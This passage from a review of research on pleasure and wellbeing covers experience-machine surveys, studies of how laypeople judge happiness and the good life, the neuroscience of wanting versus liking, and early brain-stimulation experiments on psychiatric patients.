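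Rowland also cites De Brigard's reversed scenarios, in which 87% preferred the machine to a real life in prison but only 50% preferred it to one as a millionaire in Monaco. Pleasure-weighted non-hedonism predicts this difference, but hedonism also predicts that more people will avoid prison. The difference therefore shows that pleasure matters a good deal to people, but not that anything else does.

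### Losing the people outside

In Weijers's 2018 surveys, more people accepted the machine when their family and friends had entered machines of their own. In the second survey, 68% of 101 people accepted it, compared with 42% of 140 in the first.

Each machine in these surveys serves one person, so entering would not reunite anyone. Participants in the second survey read that they would have no more contact with these people, in reality or in a machine. In the machine, they would only seem to meet "enhanced versions" of them. Participants would lose the real relationships whether or not they entered, and those who stayed out would not have the simulated ones either.

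A gap of 26 percentage points between groups of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the margin of error puts it between about 14 and 38 points. Weijers suggests in his slides that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, since refusals fell from 58% to 32%. But these figures are the shares of people who refused, and they don't measure how much anyone values reality. In the example above, 45% of people rate the real life at 10 points and the machine at 8. If losing their friends took 3 points off the real life, all of them would switch to the machine, even though the real life lost less than a third of its value.

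A hedonist can also explain the result. Life after losing everyone you love is lonely and probably unhappy, so the machine offers a larger gain in pleasure than before. Some participants may also have assumed that the machine was a good choice because everyone they trusted had chosen it. The surveys show that relationships affect the decision, as Smith suspected when he criticised De Brigard, but they do not show that relationships are good for people apart from the pleasure they bring. About a third of participants still refused, even though staying out meant living without their family and friends.

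The first survey is only weak evidence that particular traits go with accepting the machine. Weijers himself calls that analysis, which was not corrected for multiple comparisons, "fishing". If someone tests 20 traits that have no effect, about one will usually look statistically significant at the standard threshold. In the second survey, neither interest in virtual reality nor depression significantly predicted answers.

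In both surveys, people who called their social relationships supportive and rewarding were, unexpectedly, more likely to say that they should plug in. This makes some sense in the second survey, where they would have lost more of what made reality good, but it is harder to explain in the first, where their friends were still outside. The link may be due to chance, since it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance in both surveys.

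### A pill in place of a machine

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tested whether people would accept engineered pleasure in a less artificial and less disruptive form. They found that 29% accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, while 53% accepted a pill. According to Buscicchi, participants imagined taking the pill every day for the rest of their lives. It would make their experiences "almost exclusively pleasurable" without long-term damage to their health.

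The pill leaves people in the real world and takes away only what Buscicchi calls affective appropriateness, or having feelings that suit the situation. For example, a man who takes the pill would enjoy his mother's funeral. Buscicchi therefore argues that the pill and the machine test different values, though people may also respond differently partly because they mind pleasure less when it comes from something familiar. To use a machine to test whether people value fitting feelings, we would have to offer two simulated lives with the same events, one with feelings that suit those events and the other with extra pleasure throughout.

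Nearly half of those offered the pill refused it, though it would not have cut them off from reality, so a wish to stay in contact with reality can't be their whole reason. Some may think that grief and anger are sometimes the right things to feel. Others may dislike taking drugs, or worry about what constant pleasure would do to their judgment. A mother who feels wonderful while her child has a fever might be slower to call a doctor. A hedonist could share this worry, since the delay might cause a great deal of suffering.

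Hindriks and Douven also offered a machine that would save people from a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences. Only 26% accepted it, not significantly different from the 29% who accepted the ordinary machine. This is hard to explain with pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, which Rowland illustrates with a person who faces a life of inescapable misery and would do better to plug in. If we give the miserable life 1 point of pleasure and the machine 8, everyone in the table above should accept, since even the people who care most about reality give it a weight of only 5. Much larger weights could explain the 26%, but then far fewer than 55% should have chosen the machine for Boris.

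The discrepancy may arise because people deciding for themselves do not believe their future will be so bleak, or hope to improve it, which would be another case of imaginative resistance. It may also arise because the 87% of De Brigard's students who preferred the machine to prison were imagining that they already lived in the machine, so they did not have to give up a familiar life to avoid the misery. Whatever the explanation, a fixed weight for reality does not predict people's answers in all of these cases.

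According to the encyclopedia, a later study, Inglis (2021), asked participants at a Chinese university to suppose that every sentient being was connected to a machine that produces a constant high like that of heroin. The machine provides no simulated world, so nobody would have even simulated activities or relationships. Only 5.3% said this was a good future that we should want to achieve. We can't treat the gap between this figure and the pill's 53% as a measure of how much people value being able to do things, because participants were judging a future for everyone, which invites moral objections, and some may have pictured the constant high as boring or disgusting.

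Hindriks and Douven came closer to that question with a third offer, a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. Someone who takes it stays in the real world, keeps the same friends and gains abilities instead of losing them, so the usual reasons for refusing the machine do not apply. Even wide acceptance of such a pill would not show that people value ability for its own sake. Being able to do more usually makes life more enjoyable, so a hedonist would want the pill too. If pleasure were held equal, people could again choose ability without giving anything up. A better test would require them to give up some pleasure, for instance by offering a pianist a pill that makes her play better but enjoy it slightly less.

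## How people judge happy but deceived lives, and what they would trade for happiness

People deciding whether to enter a machine or take a pill consider more than how good the result would be for them. They may worry about their children, distrust the technology or dread the change itself. Researchers can remove many of these concerns by describing a life already under way and asking how well it is going for the person living it. The answers favour mental-state theories more than refusals to enter Nozick's machine do.

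### A cheerful man whose family despises him

In *Happiness and well-being: Is it all in your head?* (2024), the philosophers Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron tested whether the ordinary use of words like "happy" and "doing well" depends on a person's state of mind or on the conditions of their life. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Masur, Leiter and colleagues (2024), describes the experiments based on an earlier manuscript. In the first two, participants read about a man who feels cheerful and satisfied, but only because he does not know that his family and friends despise him. Before and after learning of the deception, they rated whether he was happy, was doing well, or had a good or enviable life, depending on the study. In the last two experiments, Kneer and Haybron combined good and bad circumstances with good and bad states of mind to see which affected the ratings more.

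State of mind affected participants' ratings far more than circumstances did, whichever term they were rating. For about two thirds of participants, circumstances made no difference to whether they judged someone "happy". Circumstances had more influence on ratings of "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life", and the manuscript calls their effect on judgments of wellbeing "sizeable".

The man is in nearly the same position as Kagan's deceived businessman, whom many philosophers consider much worse off than a man with the same experiences who is not deceived. Ordinary participants seem to think that the deception makes him worse off, but that his cheerfulness matters more. This supports the view that wellbeing is mostly a matter of how life feels, but not strict mental-state theories, on which the deception does not make him worse off at all.

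The same person could make these judgments and, like 84% of students, refuse Nozick's machine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misery is worth 2 points, great cheerfulness 8, and being truly loved and in touch with reality another 3. When this person rates the lives in the experiment, a change of mood moves her rating by 6 points and a change of circumstances by only 3. If she is then offered the machine and her own life feels like a 6, staying out is worth 9 and going in is worth 8, so she refuses. Her answers differ because the experiment contrasted good states of mind with bad ones, whereas the machine usually offers more pleasure to someone whose life is already decent.

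Unlike the person in the tank, the deceived man also does real work, goes to real places and makes real decisions. And the participants are not asked to give anything up.

### Good lives and good people

People who choose between lives may also have something broader than wellbeing in mind. Kneer and Haybron tested this in *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* with 283 participants, who each read about a morally good character and a morally bad one. In one pair, Simon owns a plantation in the American South in the early 1800s, and his slaves live in harsh conditions. Bernard is a doctor in the same region who has cured many people. Both have close families, enjoy their days and sleep well at night.

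Simon's cruelty hardly affected how happy participants thought he was or how well he was doing. Across this and two similar scenarios, the good and bad characters differed by 0.36 standard deviations on "happy" and 0.43 on "doing well". These differences came from about a quarter of participants, and the rest rated the two characters the same. On "leads a good life", however, the gap was 1.02 standard deviations. The bad characters still scored around the middle of the scale, which suggests that a "good life" includes both being good and doing well. Morality did not affect even this rating for about a third of participants.

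Earlier research by Jonathan Phillips and colleagues found that morality did affect judgments of happiness. In one of their stories, a nurse feels good almost every day because she gives sick children vitamins; in another version, she feels good because she poisons them. *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* (Kneer and Haybron, 2023) reports that participants rated the happiness of good characters at an average of 6.34 out of 7 and that of bad characters at 5.44. Kneer and Haybron suspect that readers don't believe a child poisoner is at peace with herself, which would be another case of imaginative resistance. They chose slavery and tribal warfare because a person might take part in those with an easy conscience if everyone around them approved.

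This explanation is plausible, but it can be made to fit almost any result. In a comment on The Brains Blog's *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm described a study in which the character was gay. Participants who thought this immoral tended not to call him happy, while those who had no objection did. The first group may have assumed that he was secretly miserable, or they may have treated "happy" as a word of praise and withheld it, as Smart thought people did with the electrode operator.

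The distinction affects how we read the machine surveys. A student who says she would not plug in may mean that life in a tank is not a good life, in the broad sense that includes what she does for others. She could still think that she would do very well there.

### Happiness against success and fulfilled wishes

Kneer and Haybron compared state of mind with circumstances but did not test the satisfaction of desires separately. Masur and colleagues compared all three by having 1,253 online participants each read one story about Richard, a painter, investor or footballer. The stories varied one factor at a time (his happiness, his success or whether he had wanted that career) and kept the other two favourable. Participants then answered "How well did Richard's life go for him?" on a scale from 1 to 7.

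| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Getting the career he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

All three made a difference, and happiness made by far the largest. Moving Richard from sad to happy added 2.8 points, compared with 1.3 for success and 1.0 for getting the career he wanted. But about two thirds of the happiness effect comes from the step between sad and neutral. Between neutral and high, happiness added 0.9 points, about the same as success (0.8) or getting the career he wanted (1.0). Participants thought it very bad for Richard to be sad all his life, but they did not treat extra happiness as worth more than other good things. As a justification for engineered pleasure, these results support relieving misery much more strongly than adding bliss to a life that is already all right.

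Even the effect of sadness may not be due to feeling alone. The sad painter "feels he has never lived up to his ultimate promise", so some participants may have rated him lower for failing by his own standards.

In a second study, with 1,128 people, Masur and colleagues compared happiness with the other two goods. In one story, Jenny enjoys teaching ballet in a small town, but she always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she has become that ballerina and feels bad from morning to night. Across several characters, happy people who lacked what they wanted were rated 5.57 on average, and unhappy people who had it were rated 3.71. Happy but unsuccessful people averaged 5.02, and successful but unhappy people 3.89.

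Masur and colleagues conclude that laypeople are pluralists about wellbeing who give happiness the most weight. A fair comparison would require Jenny, the character in their stories, to be as happy in one story as she is successful in another, and they admit they can't be sure she is. They rely more on a regression analysis, in which participants' ratings of Jenny's happiness predicted their ratings of her life better than ratings of her success or satisfied wishes did.

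Another problem is that the happy Jenny has more than happiness. She goes bowling with friends and likes her students, while the ballerina spends her weekends trying to impress celebrities so they will keep inviting her to parties. An objective-list theorist who counts friendship as a good could also prefer the small-town life. None of the stories separates good feeling from its ordinary sources, as a drug or an electrode would.

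Professional philosophers give happiness a smaller role than laypeople do. Masur and colleagues report that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 13% accepted hedonism, 19% a desire theory and 53% an objective-list theory. Philosophers may have better reasons, or different intuitions. Some may also have rejected hedonism only because it implies that nothing besides happiness matters, a claim most of the laypeople would presumably reject too.

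### Feeling good and being satisfied

A person can feel good most days and still be dissatisfied with life. Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina (2022), in *Not More than a Feeling*, used such cases to find out whether people use "happy" to mean feeling good or being satisfied with life. They described John, a physicist who spends four years trying and failing to prove some hypotheses about space-time. In one version, he enjoys the work almost every day but is dissatisfied with his life. In another, he is satisfied with his life but feels bad most of the time.

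In their second study, 402 participants rated John's happiness at an average of 5.14 out of 7 when he felt good and 3.23 when he was merely satisfied. The first study, with 241 participants, showed the same pattern. So people seem to call someone "happy" if they feel good, whatever they think of their life as a whole.

Participants also had trouble separating feeling good from being satisfied. In the first study, 32% of those who read that John felt good but was dissatisfied said afterwards that he was satisfied. In the second, participants rated the satisfied and dissatisfied versions of John less than half a point apart on satisfaction. Reuter and colleagues conclude that judging that someone feels good leads directly to judging that they are satisfied, even when the story says otherwise. In every experiment in this section, readers may similarly be assuming good things about a cheerful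 character's life that the researchers left out.

People seem to distinguish feeling good from being satisfied with life more clearly when they evaluate their own lives. ScienceAlert reports on a study in which good and bad feelings explained a substantial part of people's satisfaction with their lives, but not all of it.

### Choosing against one's own happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest, as they would if they cared only about happiness. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. One question offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 that allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 with unusual hours and about six hours of sleep. Most participants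 said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier, but some were asked only one of these questions so that one answer could not influence the other.

The option people said they would choose matched the one they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. The mismatches ran in a consistent direction. Among the Denver patients, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1% did the reverse. Among the students, the figures were 23% and 1%. As a check, the study included a choice between an apple and an orange, where only enjoyment should matter, and just 5% of those answers conflicted.

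Conflicts were most common in a choice of career. Among students who expected one path to make them happier than the other, 62% thought it would be the one that followed their interests, yet more than half of these would take the practical path instead. Similarly, 44% expected to be happier at a fun, sociable college than at a highly selective one, and half of them would still choose the selective one. (They were already at Cornell, so many had perhaps made that choice before.)

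Benjamin and colleagues also asked how each option would affect other parts of life. Expected happiness was the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain choices that happiness did not. A desire theorist can take this as evidence that people want more for themselves than happiness. A hedonist can reply that people often choose what is good for someone else or misjudge what is good for themselves. Choosing for the sake of family happiness fits the first explanation well. Purpose and control are harder for the hedonist to explain, unless people pursue them out of habit or because they wrongly expect to enjoy them later.

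### What people would give up to be happy

The scenarios in that study involved fairly small sacrifices. *Would you choose to be happy?* (Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, 2017) tested larger ones. According to an LSE Business Review piece of the same name, the researchers gave around 6,500 people in the UK, and a similar number in the US, pairs of lives. In one pair, for example, you are either satisfied with your life but do not have enough money to get by, or have enough money but are not satisfied. Depending on the question, happiness meant satisfaction with life, good daily mood or a feeling that one's activities are worthwhile. The ranges below cover all three meanings and come from *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021).

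| What the happier life lacks | UK participants choosing the happier life |
|---|---|
| Health | 29–43% |
| Income | 57–67% |
| Family | 59–69% |
| Education | 62–72% |
| Career success | 71–82% |

Most people would rather be happy than successful or well off, but would rather be healthy than happy. Participants were most willing to choose happiness when it meant good daily mood, the meaning closest to what engineered pleasure would supply. In the four trades where most participants chose happiness, between 18% and 43% still chose the other life.

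Each participant also said which life was better, and these answers hardly differed from what they would choose. This fits poorly with the idea that people judge lives by one standard and choose by another. Whose life it is seems to matter more, since participants were more willing to put happiness before health when the lives belonged to imaginary people. Similarly, Weijers's students accepted the machine more readily for Boris than for themselves.

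Some participants may have picked health because they could not imagine being ill and happy. Adler and colleagues examined this in 2019 with about 4,000 people in the UK and US. They told participants that both lives would be equally long, and told a random half that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and regain their former happiness. This time the split between health and happiness was close to even. The information made people only slightly more likely to choose the happy life. A few sentences may not change long-held beliefs about illness, so the result weakens the hedonist's explanation but does not rule it out.

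Participants' own lives made a much bigger difference. People in poor health were more likely to choose happiness, and happier people were more likely to choose it for themselves, though not for a friend. In the 2017 study, richer people tended to prefer money to happiness, according to a summary from LSE (London School of Economics). This looks like status quo bias, in which people favor what they already have. But part of the pattern may come from experience, since someone who has lived with illness for years knows better than a healthy person how much it matters.

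In 2014, Benjamin and colleagues extended their method to 136 aspects of life to find weights for a single index of wellbeing. According to a summary by Adler and colleagues, health and happiness were both important, but health mattered more when people chose for themselves and happiness mattered more when the choice concerned their family.

### Pills that change who someone is

Nearly half of Hindriks and Douven's participants refused the mood pill. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, offer a possible reason. In four studies, they asked healthy young people about drugs that would improve various traits. Participants were much less willing to change traits they considered fundamental to who they are. For example, they were more willing to improve their concentration than their ease around other people.

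Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) reports how participants ranked 19 traits by how fundamental they were. They considered kindness and empathy the most fundamental, and reflexes and rote memory the least. Mood came fourth from the top, just below self-confidence. A pill for constant good feeling would therefore alter a trait they saw as close to the core of themselves. The concern they mentioned most often was authenticity.

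However, an advertising slogan was enough to remove this reluctance. When the slogan presented a drug as enabling the person's true self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred drugs for less fundamental ones. If people stop objecting to an artificial mood when it is described as their own, even though the drug does the same thing, their objection may not reflect a settled view about what makes life go well. Or people may care a great deal about authenticity, and the slogan may have persuaded them, rightly or wrongly, that the drug would not threaten it. Moral disapproval had little to do with the reluctance, since the moral acceptability of a drug predicted whether people wanted it to be legal but not whether they would take it.

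### Evidence from other countries

Nearly all of these participants lived in rich Western countries, and most answered in English. *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* cites the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's claim that many languages may have no equivalent of "good life". Kneer and Haybron's finding that a cruel man can be doing well without leading a good life might therefore depend partly on the English phrase.

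Carlquist, Ulleberg and colleagues (2016), in *Everyday Understandings of Happiness, Good Life, and Satisfaction*, asked Norwegian adults about the three terms in the title and found that the terms overlap but refer to different aspects of wellbeing. This extends the distinction to another language, though hardly to a very different society. Carmona Díaz (2024) examines whether the good life includes more than wellbeing in *The folk conception of the good life*, a doctoral thesis at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia.

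In Adler and colleagues' samples from the UK and US, older people and those from non-White ethnic backgrounds were more likely to choose health over happiness. Such differences within countries are a reason to expect differences between them. The closest comparison from Asia is Inglis's survey at a Chinese university, but its question was about a future for everyone, so we cannot tell from it how Chinese participants would have rated Jenny or the deceived man.

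## Wanting and liking as separate processes

Experiments on the brain can produce a strong reward directly, while survey participants only read about one. Olds and Milner's rats pressed a lever to send current into their brains, and Smart took this as a sign of pleasure. Neuroscientists have since found that the brain processes that make an animal pursue a reward are partly separate from those that make it pleasant. The lever-pressing may therefore show how much the rats wanted the current, but not whether it felt good.

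### The self-stimulating rats

Olds and Milner published their discovery in 1954, and *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes how the experiments worked. A pair of thin silver wires ran through the rat's skull into its brain. When the rat stepped on a pedal, the wires delivered a shock lasting at most half a second, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get another. With the current off, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour because the pedal lay under the box's only opening. After that, they pressed about five times an hour or less. With the current on, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 when the electrode was in the most effective region. At some other sites the shock acted as a punishment, and the rats stopped after two or three presses.

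To test whether the rats pressed only from a compulsion caused by being shut in a small box, Olds made them work for the current in other ways. In a maze, they learned the route almost as fast as hungry rats running for food. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth, although they had received no current since the day before. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid. Well-fed rats seeking brain stimulation tolerated far more painful foot shocks than rats seeking food after 24 hours without any. One rat, with its electrode in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control hunger, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate.

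In 1956 Olds called such sites "pleasure centers in the brain". But these tests measured how hard a rat would work for the next shock, not its reaction when the shock came. The hypothalamic sites with the highest rates of pressing were also usually ones where stimulation made rats eat more, as if they were hungrier, which fits awkwardly with the idea that it gave them pleasure. Olds saw no contradiction, since a sexual stimulus can also arouse an animal and reward it at the same time. By his last publication, in 1977, he was less sure. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, quote him as saying that it was still unknown whether rewards share a common denominator, such as pleasure.

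### How to measure each one

Liking is the pleasure a person feels from a reward, and wanting is the motivation to get it. The two usually go together. Someone who smells coffee wants a cup and then enjoys drinking it, so an experimenter who only counts cups can't tell whether wanting or liking explains the drinking.

Researchers measure wanting by what an animal will do to get a reward, such as how often it presses a lever, how fast it runs or how much it eats. With people, they can also measure physical effort, ask how strongly someone craves the reward or see how much they will pay for it.

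Liking is harder to measure in an animal that can't describe its feelings. The psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues put a sweet or bitter solution into a rat's mouth and record its facial reactions. Rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues rhythmically at a sweet taste, but gape and shake their heads at a bitter one. Newborn babies and apes react similarly. The rat does nothing to get the solution, so its reaction doesn't depend on how willing it is to work. The reaction also changes with hunger and when the rat learns to dislike a taste, so it isn't a fixed reflex.

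These reactions do not prove that a rat consciously feels pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach write "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the measurable reaction and without them when they mean the feeling. People can rate their own pleasure, but ratings have problems too. For example, two people may rate the same experience differently because one has lived through childbirth or a severe injury and so has a wider range of feelings to compare it with.

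### Rats without dopamine

In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward circuits, produced pleasure. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson believed it too, as they recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024). If they had been right, rats without dopamine would have stopped liking sugar.

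Berridge's group used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in two of the main reward areas of rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but when the experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, they reacted as normal rats do. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that didn't act on dopamine made them like another sweet taste more. So their liking could still rise and fall, even though they no longer sought out anything they liked.

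Evidence from people also suggests that wanting and liking are separate. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, but patients rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do. In cocaine studies, drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted cocaine but not how pleasant they said it was.

### More wanting without more liking

Berridge and Elliot Valenstein ran the opposite test in 1991 by stimulating the hypothalamus, a typical site for self-stimulation. The rats ate at least four times as much as normal but showed no more liking for sugar, which is evidence against the idea that the current made them eat by making food taste better. If anything, they sometimes gaped and shook their heads at the sugar during stimulation, as they would at something bitter.

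Some parts of the brain can increase liking, but they are small. In rats, one such "hedonic hotspot" occupies about a cubic millimetre of the nucleus accumbens, or a tenth of its volume. Experimenters injected tiny amounts of drugs into the hotspot, including opioids, which act on the same receptors as morphine. They also injected opioids into a "coldspot" further back. Berridge and Kringelbach report these effects:

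| What the experimenters stimulated | Wanting to eat | Liking for sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid receptors in the hotspot | Rises | At least doubles |
| Dopamine in the hotspot | Rises | Does not change |
| Opioid receptors in the coldspot | Rises | Falls by about half |

In the coldspot, the same injection increased wanting but reduced liking. A researcher who measured only how much these rats ate would wrongly conclude that all three injections made food more enjoyable.

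Rats still like sugar normally after damage to the accumbens hotspot, so it is not a pleasure centre in Olds's sense either. A second hotspot, in the nearby ventral pallidum, seems to matter more for everyday pleasure, because rats with damage there react to sugar with disgust.

Some people with Parkinson's disease show a similar split between wanting and liking. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges. Some begin to gamble, shop or binge eat compulsively, but according to Berridge and Kringelbach, these patients do not typically report intense pleasure. Others take far more of their dopamine medication than prescribed. In a brain-imaging study of such patients, the amount of dopamine their medication released correlated with how much they wanted the drug but not with how much they liked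 it.

An animal can even want something it has no reason to like. In one experiment, researchers stimulated the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it a mildly painful shock. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The stimulation did not make the shocks less unpleasant.

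### Incentive salience

Berridge and Robinson call the kind of wanting that dopamine produces "incentive salience". It makes a reward, or something associated with it, attract attention and seem worth pursuing. If a lever always appears before food, a rat that has learned this may run to the lever and ignore the place where the food arrives.

How strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on what the animal has learned about it and on the animal's state at the time. Hunger, stress or excitement can make the same cue much more attractive. Context also affects craving. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight, when they know they can't smoke, but begin to feel it shortly before landing.

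Robinson and Berridge use incentive salience to explain addiction. In susceptible people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues, sometimes for years. Wanting therefore grows while liking stays the same or declines. In a ten-year study, drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. The theory also explains why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, which is hard to explain if they take the drug only to relieve withdrawal.

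Uncertainty about a reward may increase wanting, as drugs can. Rats are more attracted to a cue when a reward follows it half the time than when a reward follows it every time. Robinson and Berridge suggest that this effect may be especially relevant to gambling.

On another influential account, dopamine is a teaching signal. It marks the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, which helps the animal learn what to expect next time. The two accounts are hard to separate because a cue that predicts more reward usually also becomes more attractive. Berridge and Kringelbach recommend changing an animal's hunger or thirst during an experiment, which can alter how much it wants a reward without teaching it anything new. Neither account requires dopamine to produce pleasure.

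### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economists and psychologists make a related distinction between decision utility, which is the value a person places on an option, as inferred from their choices, and experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels while it is happening. An economist who treats choices as a measure of welfare assumes that the two agree, at least roughly.

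Decision utility and experienced utility do not match wanting and liking exactly. Choices also reflect beliefs, plans and concern for other people, so someone may rationally choose a thing without feeling any pull toward it. Incentive salience is one reason decision utility can be higher than experienced utility.

An experiment with cocaine users shows how much wanting and liking can differ. The users could press one of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button gave them salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too low for them to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and insisted they had tried them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Their choices suggest that the cocaine had value for them, although they reported no pleasure from it and did not know that they preferred it.

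This result also bears on what people tell researchers about their choices. Benjamin and colleagues compared people's choices with the happiness they expected from the options, rather than the happiness they went on to feel. The cocaine users' choices didn't match their own account of what they were choosing. People with addictions may also want a drug that they no longer expect to enjoy much.

### Cocaine, music and other conflicting evidence

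Cocaine raises dopamine and many people find it intensely pleasant, which is a problem for the view that dopamine produces only wanting. According to the review *Music, mental health, and immunity*, people feel more euphoria when more dopamine is released in part of the reward system. However, Berridge and Kringelbach cite studies in which dopamine release correlated much better with ratings of wanting than with ratings of liking.

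The review gives two explanations for the euphoria cocaine causes. The first is that cocaine may also cause the brain to release its own opioids, which then produce real pleasure. This can be tested, and the review reports that opioid-blocking drugs reduce the high. The second is that people mistake strong wanting for pleasure, because everything around them suddenly seems attractive. That may happen, but it is a risky argument to rely on, because if researchers can reinterpret any report of pleasure from a dopamine drug as wanting, no such report could count against their theory.

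An experiment with music more directly challenges the idea that dopamine affects only wanting. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues, 2019), 27 healthy people took capsules of levodopa (which the body turns into dopamine), risperidone (which blocks dopamine receptors) and a placebo in separate sessions. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both the pleasure people took in music and their motivation to hear it, and risperidone reduced both.

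The same group then tested opioids in *The role of opioid transmission in music-induced pleasure* (Mas-Herrero, Ferreri and colleagues, 2023). They gave 21 people an opioid (oxycodone), an opioid blocker (naltrexone) and a placebo. Participants rated their pleasure while listening to music, and could bid up to €1.99 for songs. Neither drug changed their ratings or the number of chills they reported, although the rat experiments suggest that oxycodone should increase pleasure and naltrexone should reduce it. The statistical analysis strongly favoured no effect on either measure. The results for the bids were inconclusive.

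At moments of high pleasure, participants' skin sweated more after oxycodone than after naltrexone. This partly fits the rat evidence, which also concerns bodily reactions rather than reported feelings. Mas-Herrero and colleagues suggest that music may reach the opioid system through dopamine. But if opioids then produced the felt pleasure, the opioid drugs should have changed the participants' pleasure ratings, and they did not.

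Other studies of music and opioids disagree. *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids* (Mallik, Chanda and Levitin, 2017) reported that naltrexone weakened both positive and negative emotions, so the drug may dull feeling in general. A later study of 49 people found no effect on reported pleasure. Brain scans in *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* linked chills to opioid activity in the nucleus accumbens. However, Berridge and Kringelbach (2008) warn in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure* that brain activity can accompany pleasure without causing it, and scans alone cannot show which is happening.

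The chemistry of wanting is also less clear-cut in people than in rats. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) gave 131 volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo, then offered them food and gentle touch. Both blockers reduced the physical effort people made. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, the opioid blocker reduced wanting, but the dopamine blocker had no significant effect. That experiment had no measurements from before people took the drugs, so the groups may have differed from the start.

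Robinson and Berridge write that there is now a consensus that dopamine's main role in reward is to produce wanting, not liking. The theory is their own, and much of the evidence for it comes from rats tasting sugar. The music results suggest that dopamine can affect pleasure in people, at least when the reward is more abstract than a sweet taste. Even if it does, wanting and liking still count as separate processes if one can change without the other, as happened in the rats that ate four times as much without liking sugar more.

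### When effort is a poor guide to enjoyment

A recent review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that wanting normally follows the value of a reward, and that many exceptions involve artificial interference with dopamine. If so, the effort people make is usually reasonable evidence of what they enjoy. For example, someone who crosses town every week to eat at the same restaurant probably likes the food.

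But engineered pleasure often involves this kind of interference. A drug or an electrode can act on wanting directly, which may break the usual link between effort and enjoyment. The effect of uncertainty on rats suggests that an unpredictable reward might also weaken the link, without any drug or surgery. In such cases, how hard someone works for a reward, or how often they return to it, does not show how much they enjoy it. Researchers need to measure pleasure separately, when the reward arrives.

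This problem does not affect Smart's thought experiment, because he stipulated that his electrode operator was contented. But the rat experiments no longer provide much evidence that such contentment is possible. Berridge and Valenstein showed that the current did not make sugar more pleasant, though it might still have felt good in itself. A patient with an electrode in a similar place can report how the current feels, which a rat cannot do.

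## Patients with electrodes in reward circuits

Surgeons began putting electrodes into the reward circuits of psychiatric patients in the 1950s. It is often hard to find out what these patients said about the stimulation, because doctors tended to summarise what patients felt instead of quoting them, and later writers changed details when retelling some cases. Most reports cover one patient or a handful, and all the patients were ill. Some of the early patients lived in institutions or were in police custody when they agreed to take part.

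### Heath's first self-stimulators

The psychiatrist Robert Heath ran the best-known early programme, at Tulane University in New Orleans. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality*, most of his patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. He implanted electrodes through holes drilled in the skull and left them in place, for a few days at first and later for years. He was particularly interested in what he called the septal region, deep in the front of the brain. Berridge and Kringelbach note that Heath's label covered several structures, including the nucleus accumbens, where Berridge's group later found a hedonic hotspot in rats.

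Heath gave some patients a button to stimulate their own brains. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he described two of them and concluded that patients will press at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". Nine years before he published his most famous case, he had therefore recognized that frequent pressing does not necessarily indicate pleasure.

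Delgado (1969), in *Physical Control of the Mind*, describes two patients who are probably the same pair. One, a man with narcolepsy, had a small stimulator with several buttons and a counter for 17 weeks. He pressed the septal button most. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. He might have been pressing for the good feeling, for the climax he could not reach or to stay awake, and we cannot infer which from the number of presses. The second patient, who had epilepsy, also pressed the septal button most and, according to Delgado, enjoyed it.

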